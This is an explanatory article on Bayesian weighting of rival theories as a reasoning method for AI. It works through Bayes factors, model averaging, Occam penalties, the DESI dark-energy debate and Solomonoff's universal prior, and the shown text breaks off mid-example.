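# Bayesian weighting of rival scientific theories as a reasoning method for AI

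## Theories, credences and Bayes' rule

Bayesian weighting of rival theories is a method for reasoning when nobody knows which of several plausible theories is right. A person or AI system using it assigns each theory a probability, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and predicts by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The core ideas go back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes. Statisticians now use the method to compare models, philosophers of science use it to analyse how evidence supports a hypothesis, and some AI researchers want to build machines around it, mainly because it discourages overconfidence.

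### Theories and credences

In this method, a theory is a description of part of the world that assigns probabilities to possible observations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats a theory as just a probability distribution over what the agent might observe. "This coin lands heads half the time" is a theory in this sense, but "Sleep helps memory" is not yet one, because it doesn't assign probabilities to particular test scores. A deterministic theory also qualifies, since it gives every possible observation a probability of either 1 or 0.

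A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent's credence in a theory is easy to confuse with the chance of success that the theory gives to an experiment. That chance is part of the theory's content and stays fixed, whereas the agent changes its credence in response to evidence.

The agent's set of theories consists of those to which it gives some probability. They must be mutually exclusive, and the standard form of the method assumes that one of them is true, so the agent's credences in them add up to 1. That assumption often fails in real science, but the basic rules are easiest to see where it holds.

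### Bayes' rule on ten trials

Suppose a laboratory can repeat an experiment that either succeeds or fails. Theory A gives each trial a 50% chance of success, and theory B gives it 80%. Under both theories, the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The agent starts out favouring A by 2 to 1, so its credence is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. These credences are its priors, the probabilities it assigns to the theories before taking the evidence into account. The laboratory then runs ten trials, and eight succeed.

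The next ingredient is the likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the evidence actually observed. Eight successes and two failures can come in 45 different orders. Theory A gives each order a probability of 0.5¹⁰, so its likelihood for the result is 45 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.044. For theory B the figure is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.302. Both numbers are low, which is no mark against either theory, because any exact result of a long experiment is improbable. What matters is their ratio. Theory B gave the result about 6.9 times as much probability as theory A did, so the evidence favours B by about 6.9 to 1. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. (For theories with adjustable parameters they compute it from an averaged likelihood, the marginal likelihood.)

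Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of a theory after the evidence:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". P(T) is the prior and P(D | T) is the likelihood. The denominator P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories in the set, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

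| | Prior | Likelihood of 8 in 10 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A (50%) | 0.667 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Theory B (80%) | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.101 | 0.775 |

The credence in theory B has risen from one third to about 77%. The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds on B were 1 to 2, and the evidence multiplies them by 6.9, which gives posterior odds of about 3.4 to 1.

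The agent could also have updated after each trial, using each posterior as the next prior. A success multiplies the odds on B by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying eight factors of 1.6 and two of 0.4 again gives about 6.9, regardless of the order of the trials.

The rule is simple when the theories are deterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then increases its credences in the rest by a common factor. An agent that was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another stays twice as confident. The encyclopedia applies this to the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers observed the bending of starlight that general relativity predicts. The observation ruled out possibilities that had held much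 of the physicists' confidence, so their confidence in relativity rose.

### Averaging the theories or picking one

To predict the next trial, the agent asks each theory for its forecast and weights the forecasts by the posteriors. The result is the posterior predictive:

P(next result | D) = sum over all theories T of P(next result | T, D) × P(T | D)

In the example, the chance of success is 0.225 × 0.5 + 0.775 × 0.8, or about 73%. Before the ten trials, the same calculation gave 60%.

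The 73% is a weighted average of the two theories' forecasts for a single trial, and treating it as a fixed success rate gives the wrong forecast for several trials together. A fixed rate of 73% would make three successes in a row about 39% likely, but the weighted average of the two theories' forecasts for three successes is 42%. The average is higher because the agent is unsure which theory's rate applies, and the same rate applies to all three trials.

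A common alternative is to pick the theory with the highest posterior and discard the others. After eight successes in ten trials, that theory is B, and the forecast is 80%. With seven successes, it would have been A, with a posterior of 54%, and the forecast would have been 50%. The result of one trial therefore changes this forecast by 30 percentage points, while the weighted average moves from 64% to 73%. The tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* criticizes analysts for selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data, which leads to overconfident inferences and riskier decisions than they realize.

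Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the same point to safety in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one implies that a proposed action is harmful. A system that happens to have settled on the other explanation predicts no harm, while a system that averages the two still counts half of the harm probability that the alarming explanation implies. The paper adds that ordinary neural network training does little to prevent a system from settling on one explanation, because a network that puts all its belief in one good explanation scores as well as a network that spreads its belief across several.

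Averaging predicts better in expectation, when the cases where A is true and the cases where B is true are weighted by their posterior probabilities. If B is true, the agent that picked B and forecast 80% does better than the agent that averaged and forecast 73%. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a statistics paper, describes the average as the optimal predictor on the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This optimality depends on the posterior giving the right weights. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that in practice Bayesian averages tend to predict worse than ordinary ensembles, in which several models vote. It also points out that Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one model generated the data. With plenty of data, nearly all the weight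 therefore ends up on a single model, and the average differs little from that model's forecast.

### Log-odds and KL divergence

Multiplying odds over thousands of observations is awkward, but logarithms turn the products into sums. The mathematician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, he states that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Theory B starts at ln(1/2) = −0.69 nats. Each success adds 0.47 and each failure subtracts 0.92, so ten trials with eight successes add 1.93. B finishes at 1.23 nats, the same 3.4 to 1 odds as before.

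Alan Turing used such sums when breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Good (1979), who was his statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing invented a unit for them, the deciban, which is a tenth of a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. The ten trials in the example provide 8.4 decibans.

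Turing also wanted to know in advance how much evidence a procedure would yield. For this he calculated the expected weight of evidence per observation, a quantity that now usually goes by the name of Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, after a paper of 1951. If P is the true distribution and Q another one, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outcomes of p × log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to an outcome. It is the average log-evidence per observation that separates the true distribution from the other one. If B is true, 80% of trials succeed and add 0.47 nats, and 20% fail and subtract 0.92. The average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats in B's favour for each trial. At that pace B needs some 27 trials to climb from a credence of one third to 99%. A rival much closer to A would need far longer: if the true success rate were 55%, each trial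 would add only 0.005 nats to the case against A.

This quantity is never negative, so on average the true theory gains on any rival, or stays level where the two make identical predictions. It is also asymmetric. If A is true, each trial adds an average of 0.22 nats in A's favour, slightly more than B gains per trial when B is true.

These are averages, and single runs vary widely. Even if B is true, ten trials will produce six successes or fewer about 12% of the time, and the evidence will then favour A. Good remarks that in Turing's cipher work the variance was "disconcertingly large".

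### Why follow these rules, and what they leave open

The best-known defence of the rules is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens. The argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a theory will regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the theory is true. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a study of how language models update their beliefs, use a minimal example. Exactly one of A and B is true, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B:

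- It buys a ticket on A for 0.60 and a ticket on B for 0.50, and pays 1.10 in total.
- Exactly one ticket pays out, so it gets back 1 and has lost 0.10 for certain.

The loss is guaranteed because the credences add up to 1.1. More generally, if an agent's credences break the axioms of probability, some set of bets priced according to those credences guarantees it a loss. The axioms require that credences are never negative, that certainties get 1, and that the credence in "one or the other" of two incompatible claims is the sum of the two credences. By a converse theorem, if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

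David Lewis gave a related argument about updating. Suppose the agent of the ten trials plans to raise its credence in B only to 60% if exactly eight trials succeed, where Bayes' rule gives 77%. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet on B at a price based on the 77%, and the bet lapses unless exactly eight trials succeed. If exactly eight succeed, the bookmaker buys the bet back at a price based on the 60%. A small side bet spreads the bookmaker's profit so that the agent loses about 2.3 cents per dollar at stake, however the trials turn out.

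How much these arguments prove is disputed. An agent can decline to bet, and one with incoherent credences could just as well be offered a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the argument about updating works only against an agent that has settled in advance on a rule other than Bayes' rule. It treats the possible loss as a symptom of the agent valuing the same bets in two conflicting ways. Other defences don't rely on bets. For instance, some philosophers argue that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that are closer to the truth however the world turns out.

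Each defence constrains how credences fit together but leaves their starting values almost free. An agent that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 for A, saw the same eight successes and applied the same rule would end with a credence in B of less than 1%, and it would not be vulnerable to a Dutch book. The axioms and Bayes' rule alone also do not settle how an agent should learn from experience in general. After the agent has seen a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors imply that it should become more confident that the next one will be black, and others do not.

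The argument also doesn't determine which theories belong in the set. If the true success rate is 65%, an agent that has considered only 50% and 80% can be coherent and still never discover the true rate, because a theory with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence.

Using the method in AI requires a way to set the priors and a way to approximate calculations that are too large to do exactly. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the priors on the length of the computer programs that would produce the data, giving shorter programs more weight. Decades later Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, proposed training large neural networks to approximate both the posterior over theories and the predictions averaged over them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed this into a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that explains and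 predicts without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that estimates the posterior probability that statements in ordinary language are true. They call it honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, but accept that an honest predictor can still be wrong if its prior is bad or it has too little data.

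## How evidence shifts weight between theories

Theory A fixes the success rate in advance at 50%, and theory B fixes it at 80%. Many scientific theories instead leave some numbers to be estimated from the data, such as the mass of a particle or the size of a drug's effect. A theory with these adjustable parameters doesn't give the evidence a definite probability until someone specifies how plausible each value was before the evidence came in.

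### The marginal likelihood

Under theory C, the experiment has some constant success rate p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This distribution over p is a parameter prior. It is part of theory C and separate from the agent's prior credence in C.

If the success rate is p, a particular sequence of eight successes and two failures has a probability of p⁸(1 − p)². Theory C's marginal likelihood is the average of this quantity over the parameter prior:

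∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = 1/495, with p running from 0 to 1

For any theory T with parameters θ, the formula is

P(D | T) = ∫ P(D | θ, T) × P(θ | T) dθ

A theory's marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihoods of its parameter values, each weighted by how plausible that value was before the data came in. Theory A has no parameters to average over and gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while B gives it about 1/149. The Bayes factors, which are ratios of marginal likelihoods, favour C over A by about 2 to 1 and B over C by about 3.3 to 1.

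A trial-by-trial calculation gives the same number. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success under theory C is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the eight successes come first, their probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, and the two failures then have probabilities of 1/10 and 2/11. The product is again 1/495, and any other order of the same results gives the same product. A marginal likelihood therefore also measures how well a theory predicted each result from the results before it.

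### The penalty on flexible theories

Theory C can fit the data exactly as well as B can, because it includes the rate of 80% as one of its possibilities. It still loses, because it spread its probability over many results that didn't occur:

| Successes in ten trials | Theory A (50%) | Theory B (80%) | Theory C (any rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | under 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
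| 8 | 4.4% | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 9.1% |

There are eleven possible numbers of successes, from zero to ten, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Theory C gives each of them a probability of 1/11, so it can never do very badly or very well, and it beats both rivals only if there are two or fewer successes. Spreading its probability this way penalizes C even if the agent gives all three theories the same prior. The agent did not separately mark C down for being complicated.

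Enough data can overcome it. If the experiment succeeds in 65 of 100 trials, the data favor C over A by about 11 to 1 and over B by more than 50 to 1. An agent that includes C among its theories can learn a success rate that neither A nor B allows.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, splits the marginal likelihood into the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value and a second factor, which he calls the Occam factor. The Occam factor is roughly the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible after the data, divided by the width of the range before. For theory C, the best-fit likelihood is 30.2% and the Occam factor is 0.30, and their product is the 9.1% in the table. The penalty for a parameter is small if its plausible range was narrow to begin with or if the data hardly narrow it, so counting parameters is a poor way to measure the penalty.

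Theories without adjustable parameters can also differ in how widely they spread their probability. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, describe how compilers of mathematical tables used to protect their work from copying. A number ending in 5 can be rounded up or down without much harm, so compilers rounded such numbers at random and kept a record. A table with 1,000 entries would have about 100 of them. If a rival's table showed the same pattern of rounding, the theory that the rival had copied gave that pattern a probability of 1. The theory that the rival had calculated the table independently gave it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, because it was compatible with every other pattern too. The Bayes factor for copying is therefore about 10³⁰.

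### A number sequence and the orbit of Mercury

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would continue it with 15 and 19, on the rule "add 4". But the rule that each number x is followed by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 fits equally well, and it makes the next number about −19.9.

MacKay compares the two families these rules belong to. In the arithmetic family, the first number and the number to be added can each be any whole number from −50 to 50. One of the 101 × 101 equally likely combinations produces the data, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. In the cubic family, the first number has the same 101 possibilities, but the rule has three fractions as coefficients, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Of the 5,050 combinations for each coefficient, four give the right value for the first (−1/11, −2/22, −3/33 and −4/44), four for the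 second and two for the third. The marginal likelihood is therefore 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and the Bayes factor in favour of the arithmetic family is about forty million to one.

MacKay acknowledges that the exact figure depends on the ranges he chose. Other reasonable ranges would still give a very large figure, because the cubic family would still spread its probability over a huge number of other sequences.

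Jefferys and Berger apply the calculation to a real dispute. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory left about 43 arc-seconds of this shift per century unexplained. (An arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, a ring of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, or a small change to Newton's law of gravity. Each proposal contained a quantity they could adjust to match the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such quantity and predicted 42.9 arc-seconds.

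Jefferys and Berger use an observed value of 41.6 arc-seconds with a standard deviation of 2.0, taken from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity. If Einstein's theory is right, the probability density at 41.6 is about 0.16. For the adjustable Newtonian theory's parameter, they choose a normal prior centred on zero, because Newton's theory was well established and large departures from it were less believable than small ones. They set the prior's standard deviation at 50 arc-seconds, since an effect as large as 100 would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Under this prior, the Newtonian theory's density at 41.6 is 0.0056, and the Bayes factor is 28.6 in Einstein's favour. The Newtonian theory would have fitted better than Einstein's, with a density of 0.20, if its parameter had been set to exactly 41.6.

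The choice of 50 arc-seconds is open to doubt, so Jefferys and Berger repeat the calculation for every possible width. The Bayes factor never falls below 27.76. They also drop the assumption of a normal curve and allow any prior that is symmetric around zero and declines on both sides, and the Bayes factor still favours relativity by at least 15 to 1. This result is much more robust than a single Bayes factor, because it would fail only for a prior that favoured values near 43 from the start. A theory with such a prior would need a reason for it other than the observation itself.

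### How a wider prior can reverse the verdict

The Bayes factor for Mercury has a lower limit but no upper limit. With a Newtonian prior 500 arc-seconds wide instead of 50, the factor would favor relativity by about 200 to 1, and with a width of 5,000 it would do so by about 2,000 to 1. The factor grows even though the observation is the same, because a wider prior puts more of the adjustable theory's probability on enormous effects that nobody saw.

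In the Mercury case a wider prior only strengthens a conclusion that already holds, but in other cases it reverses the conclusion. Suppose, as Berger and Sellke (1987) do, that a quantity is exactly zero under a simple theory, while under an adjustable theory it has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. An experiment measures the quantity with standard error s, and the result is z standard errors from zero.

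Under the simple theory, the measurement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Under the adjustable theory, uncertainty about the quantity adds to the measurement error, and the standard deviation is √(s² + τ²). Dividing the first density by the second at the observed value gives the Bayes factor in favour of the simple theory:

B = √(1 + r²) × exp(−(z²/2) × r²/(1 + r²)), where r = τ/s

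The exponential term reflects the adjustable theory's better fit and can't fall below exp(−z²/2), however wide the prior becomes. The square root is the penalty for spreading probability, and it grows without limit as r increases. A wide enough prior therefore makes B greater than 1 for any fixed z.

Take z = 3, which scientists call a 3σ ("three sigma") result. If the simple theory is true, a result at least this far from zero has a probability of only 0.27%, and the usual significance test rejects the theory. The Bayes factors look quite different:

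| Prior width ÷ standard error | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 to 1 for the adjustable theory |
| 3 | 18 to 1 for the adjustable theory |
| 10 | 8.6 to 1 for the adjustable theory |
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 for the simple theory |
| 1,000 | 11 to 1 for the simple theory |

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. It also appears when the prior stays the same and the experiment collects more data. More data shrink the standard error, so a result that stays at 3σ corresponds to an ever smaller departure from zero, while most of the adjustable theory's prior lay on much larger departures. If the quantity does differ from zero, however, z grows with the data and the exponential term eventually dominates.

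People who distrust Bayes factors take the table as a reason to avoid them, because the answer depends on a width that often has no good justification. Berger and Sellke themselves call the choice of scale "particularly troubling". But the table is also a reason to distrust significance tests. No width favors the adjustable theory by more than about 18 to 1, which is far weaker evidence than a figure of 0.27% seems to indicate. If both theories start at 50%, the simple one keeps a probability of at least 5%.

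### Does dark energy change over time?

Cosmologists are debating two theories of dark energy, their name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe accelerate. In the standard theory, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy stays constant. A more flexible theory, w₀wₐCDM, adds two parameters: w₀ is the present ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, and wₐ describes how that ratio changes over time. The standard theory is the special case where w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0.

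In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The significance reached 4.2σ when the team added measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), which is light left over from the early universe, and a catalogue of exploding stars. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of data. They also used DES-Dovekie, a recalibrated version of the supernova catalogue DES-SN5YR:

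| Data | Significance reported by DESI | ln B | Odds from the Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7σ | −1.47 | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI + CMB | 3.1σ | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| DESI + CMB + Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | −1.70 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| DESI + CMB + Union3 | 3.8σ | +1.37 | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| DESI + CMB + DES-SN5YR | 4.2σ | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for changing |
| DESI + CMB + DES-Dovekie | none given | −0.30 | 1.3 to 1 for constant |

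The second row is a clear case of the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. At its best-fitting parameter values, the flexible theory makes the data about 500 times as probable as the standard theory does. Averaging over the parameter prior divides this advantage by about 900, which leaves the standard theory slightly ahead. Given the numerical uncertainty of 0.26 in ln B, the odds are close to even.

How far to trust that factor of 900 depends partly on the ranges allowed for the flexible theory's parameters. Ong and colleagues let w₀ range from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2, as the DESI team did. They note that another group, which reached the same qualitative conclusions, let w₀ range only from −2 to 0. Halving the range roughly doubles the flexible theory's marginal likelihood, provided that the values favoured by the data stay inside it. That alone would turn odds of 1.8 to 1 against changing dark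 energy into about 1.1 to 1 in favour. An AI system that compared the theories using default ranges would therefore get an answer that depended on those defaults.

Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, tested an alternative to the usual uniform prior. A uniform prior treats all values within its range as equally likely, but it stops being uniform if someone describes the same theory with different parameters. The Jeffreys prior avoids this problem by giving more weight to values at which a small change would strongly affect the predictions. It reversed the preference in the combinations of data that had favoured changing dark energy, but hardly moved the estimates of w₀ and wₐ. The data therefore provide much stronger evidence about which values fit best than about whether the extra parameters belong in the theory.

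This reversal doesn't establish that dark energy is constant. When a theory has several parameters, the Jeffreys prior can put too much weight on extreme values, and it still needs cut-offs. Layton and colleagues present it as a test of robustness, not as the one correct prior. They also mention an analysis that used the DES-Dovekie supernovae and found odds of 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. Ong and colleagues found odds of 1.3 to 1 against it with the same supernovae, and attribute such differences to their broader priors, different CMB data and software settings.

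Priors explain only part of the disagreement. The strongest result in the table, 28 to 1, vanished when the supernova researchers corrected their calibration. Under the standard theory, the old catalogue had conflicted with the DESI data at almost 3σ, but the flexible theory could accommodate both by adjusting its parameters. A Bayes factor compares only the theories it is given, and none of these included the possibility that the brightness measurements were slightly off.

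Astronomers still disagree about whether dark energy changes over time. In 2026 they combined decades of supernova observations into a catalogue called Unite. According to The Brighter Side of News' *2,884 exploding stars deepen the mystery of dark energy*, the catalogue shows a 3.1σ to 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy but only weak Bayesian support for it. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by the DESI result, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. DESI's full five-year analysis should appear in 2027, according to *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

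Efstathiou describes the team's claim as a 1 in 50,000 chance that the result is a fluke. But a significance test gives the probability of data at least this extreme if dark energy is constant, not the probability that dark energy is constant. Even the superseded odds of 28 to 1 would leave the standard theory with a probability of about 3.5%, if both theories started out equally probable. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025), an earlier letter by Ong's group, therefore recommends quoting a Bayes factor as betting odds and letting readers decide whether they would take the bet.

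### Is it the right score for prediction?

An agent may care less about which theory is true than about which one will forecast best from now on. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood is a poor guide to future accuracy. This is because the trial-by-trial calculation counts early forecasts as much as late ones, although a theory makes the early ones before the data have narrowed down its parameters.

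The 3σ example shows how large the distortion can be. Widening the adjustable theory's prior from 10 to 1,000 times the standard error makes its marginal likelihood almost 100 times lower, entirely because of what the theory predicted before the measurement. After the measurement, the two versions give nearly the same estimate of the quantity and nearly the same forecasts.

Engineers have used the marginal likelihood to choose between neural network designs, but Lotfi and colleagues found that in some of their comparisons, designs with a higher marginal likelihood did worse on new data. They also showed that the automatic penalty for complexity offers no protection if someone tunes the prior over parameters to fit the training data. A prior concentrated on values that already fit those data receives a high marginal likelihood because it puts very little probability elsewhere. In one of their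 tests, a model tuned this way made confident but poor predictions outside the range of its training data.

As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later forecasts. In their experiments, it tracked performance on new data better than the full marginal likelihood did. An expanded version of the paper added work on approximations. One common approximation treats the posterior over the parameters as a single peak, which can exaggerate the penalty when several separate sets of parameter values fit well.

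The reply is that the marginal likelihood serves a different purpose, and Lotfi and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it well suited to testing fixed hypotheses and give the Mercury case as an example. General relativity's prediction did not depend on data from Mercury's orbit, so leaving out early forecasts would discard the evidence at issue. Cosmologists still use the marginal likelihood this way, as the DESI analyses show. Bayes' rule also requires an agent averaging over theories to count the early forecasts, because they are part of the evidence about which theory is true. That defence assumes that one of the theories is true. If none is, it may be better to choose the weights by how well the combined forecasts perform, as a method called stacking does.

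Some statisticians would rather not compare the theories at all. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), Andrew Gelman writes that once he has set up a model he prefers to keep all of it, perhaps shrinking some parts towards zero. For dark energy, this would mean keeping w₀ and wₐ in the theory and reporting their estimated values, the part of the DESI results that barely changed when Layton and colleagues switched priors.

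## Priors based on description length

A Bayes factor only multiplies the odds an agent already has, so the agent needs starting odds. With two theories, it can divide its credence between them. To avoid leaving out the true theory, however, an agent may have to consider infinitely many, and it can't give them all the same prior, because equal priors above zero would add up to infinity. Solomonoff proposed giving lower priors to theories that take longer to write down.

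### A weight for every program

The agent writes each theory as a computer program that calculates the probabilities the theory gives to possible observations. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program of L bits gets the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Giving each program of length L a weight of 2^-L fails if every binary string counts as a program. There are 2^L strings of length L, so the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Requiring that no program is the beginning of another solves this problem. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. The string 11 could not be added to this set, because 110 and 111 both begin with it.

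A series of fair coin tosses shows why the sum can't exceed 1. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the probability that the tosses begin with a particular program of L bits is 2^−L. The programs are required not to be beginnings of one another, so the same tosses can't begin with two different programs. The probabilities for all the programs therefore add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. If the sum is below 1, the agent can divide every weight by it, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) does. A computer can also be designed to enforce the requirement. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) describes a machine that reads its program one bit at a time and can't go back. Once it halts it reads nothing more, so no program on which it halts can be the beginning of another.

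Under these weights, a theory that is 10 bits shorter than its rival starts with prior odds of 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1 in its favor. Evidence can overcome these odds fairly quickly. If theory B from the earlier example (80% successes) were true but 10 bits longer than theory A (50%), it would become as probable as A after about 36 trials on average.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Many programs can do the same job, and the shortest of them provides a natural measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

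K(x) = the smallest length(p) among all programs p with U(p) = x

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program in a fixed language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which can be large. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. By Kraft's inequality, at most one string in 1,024 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

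For a theory T, K(T) is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. The universal prior gives each computable theory a weight proportional to 2^−K(T), and the probability of the data under the resulting mixture is

P(D) = sum over all theories T of w(T) × P(D | T), with w(T) proportional to 2^−K(T)

Solomonoff's prior also has a form that refers only to programs and their output:

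M(D) = sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with D

M(D) is the probability that the universal computer prints output that begins with D when coin tosses supply its program. Bloem uses a textbook analogy in which a monkey typing at random is far more likely to produce Shakespeare's works at a computer than at a typewriter. At the computer it only has to type a program that prints them, and regularities in the text allow that program to be shorter than the text itself. The two forms of the prior differ by no more than a constant factor.

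### The log-loss guarantee and Solomonoff's bound

The main argument for such a prior is a guarantee that applies to any Bayesian mixture. The sum that defines P(D) contains the term w(T) × P(D | T), and the other terms can't be negative. P(D) is therefore at least as large as that one term. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/P(D)) ≤ log₂(1/P(D | T)) + log₂(1/w(T))

The left side is the mixture's total log-loss, the sum of log₂(1/p) over all trials, where p is the probability the mixture gave to the actual result. This total exceeds the log-loss of any theory in the set by at most log₂ of 1 over that theory's prior. In the ten trials with eight successes, theory B's log-loss is 7.2 bits and the log-loss of the mixture of A and B is 8.4 bits. The excess of 1.2 bits is within the limit for B's prior of one third, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

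Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff induction* that this holds for every sequence of results, whether or not any theory in the set is true. With weights of 2^−K(T), the mixture's excess loss over theory T is at most K(T) bits. A 1,000-bit theory can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, which averages a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the mixture can still do worse than a specialized program. On a sequence of only zeros, the mixture always has some loss, while a program that prints only zeros has none.

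Solomonoff's error bound follows if T is the true theory. The first step is to average the excess log-loss over all the data that T might produce. This average is the KL divergence of the mixture from T, and it is at most K(T) bits. The divergence splits into one term for each observation, which compares the mixture's forecast with T's. The last step uses an inequality that Li and Teng quote from the literature: the squared differences between two forecasts, added up over the possible outcomes, are at most ln 2 times their KL divergence in bits. Adding up all the observations gives

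sum over all observations of the expected squared error ≤ K(T) × ln 2

The right side doesn't grow with the number of observations, so the total error stays finite even if the observations never end, and large errors must become rare. For a theory of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693. In a success-or-failure experiment, a forecast off by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts off by this much or more is below 35,000, however long the experiment runs.

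The result is simpler if the true theory is deterministic and the agent always bets on the outcome it considers more likely. Whenever the agent is wrong, the mixture had given the actual outcome a probability of at most 50%, so P(D) falls by at least half. But P(D) can't fall below 2^−K(T), so the agent makes at most K(T) mistakes (plus a small constant if it has rescaled the weights). The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, and an agent that doesn't know K(T) can't tell how many remain.

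### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. To find M(D), it would have to identify all the programs that print D, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can recognize all of them. A computer can only approach M(D) from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints D.

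A different prior can't avoid the problem while keeping the guarantee. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. Putnam's two conditions for a universal method of prediction were that it should eventually learn every sequence a program can generate and that it should be computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both.

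For any computable method that forecasts successes and failures, there is a computable sequence that the method fails to learn. Each result in this sequence is the outcome to which the method gives the lower probability after seeing the earlier results, or failure if the two are tied. The method therefore never gives the actual result more than 50%, and it loses at least one bit on every trial. The sequence is computable because a program can run the method and pick the less likely outcome each time. A theory consisting of that program predicts every result with certainty and loses nothing.

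Theory C, with its forecast of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, provides an example:

- The first forecast is 1/2, a tie, so the first result is a failure.
- The chance of success is now 1/3, so the second result is a success.
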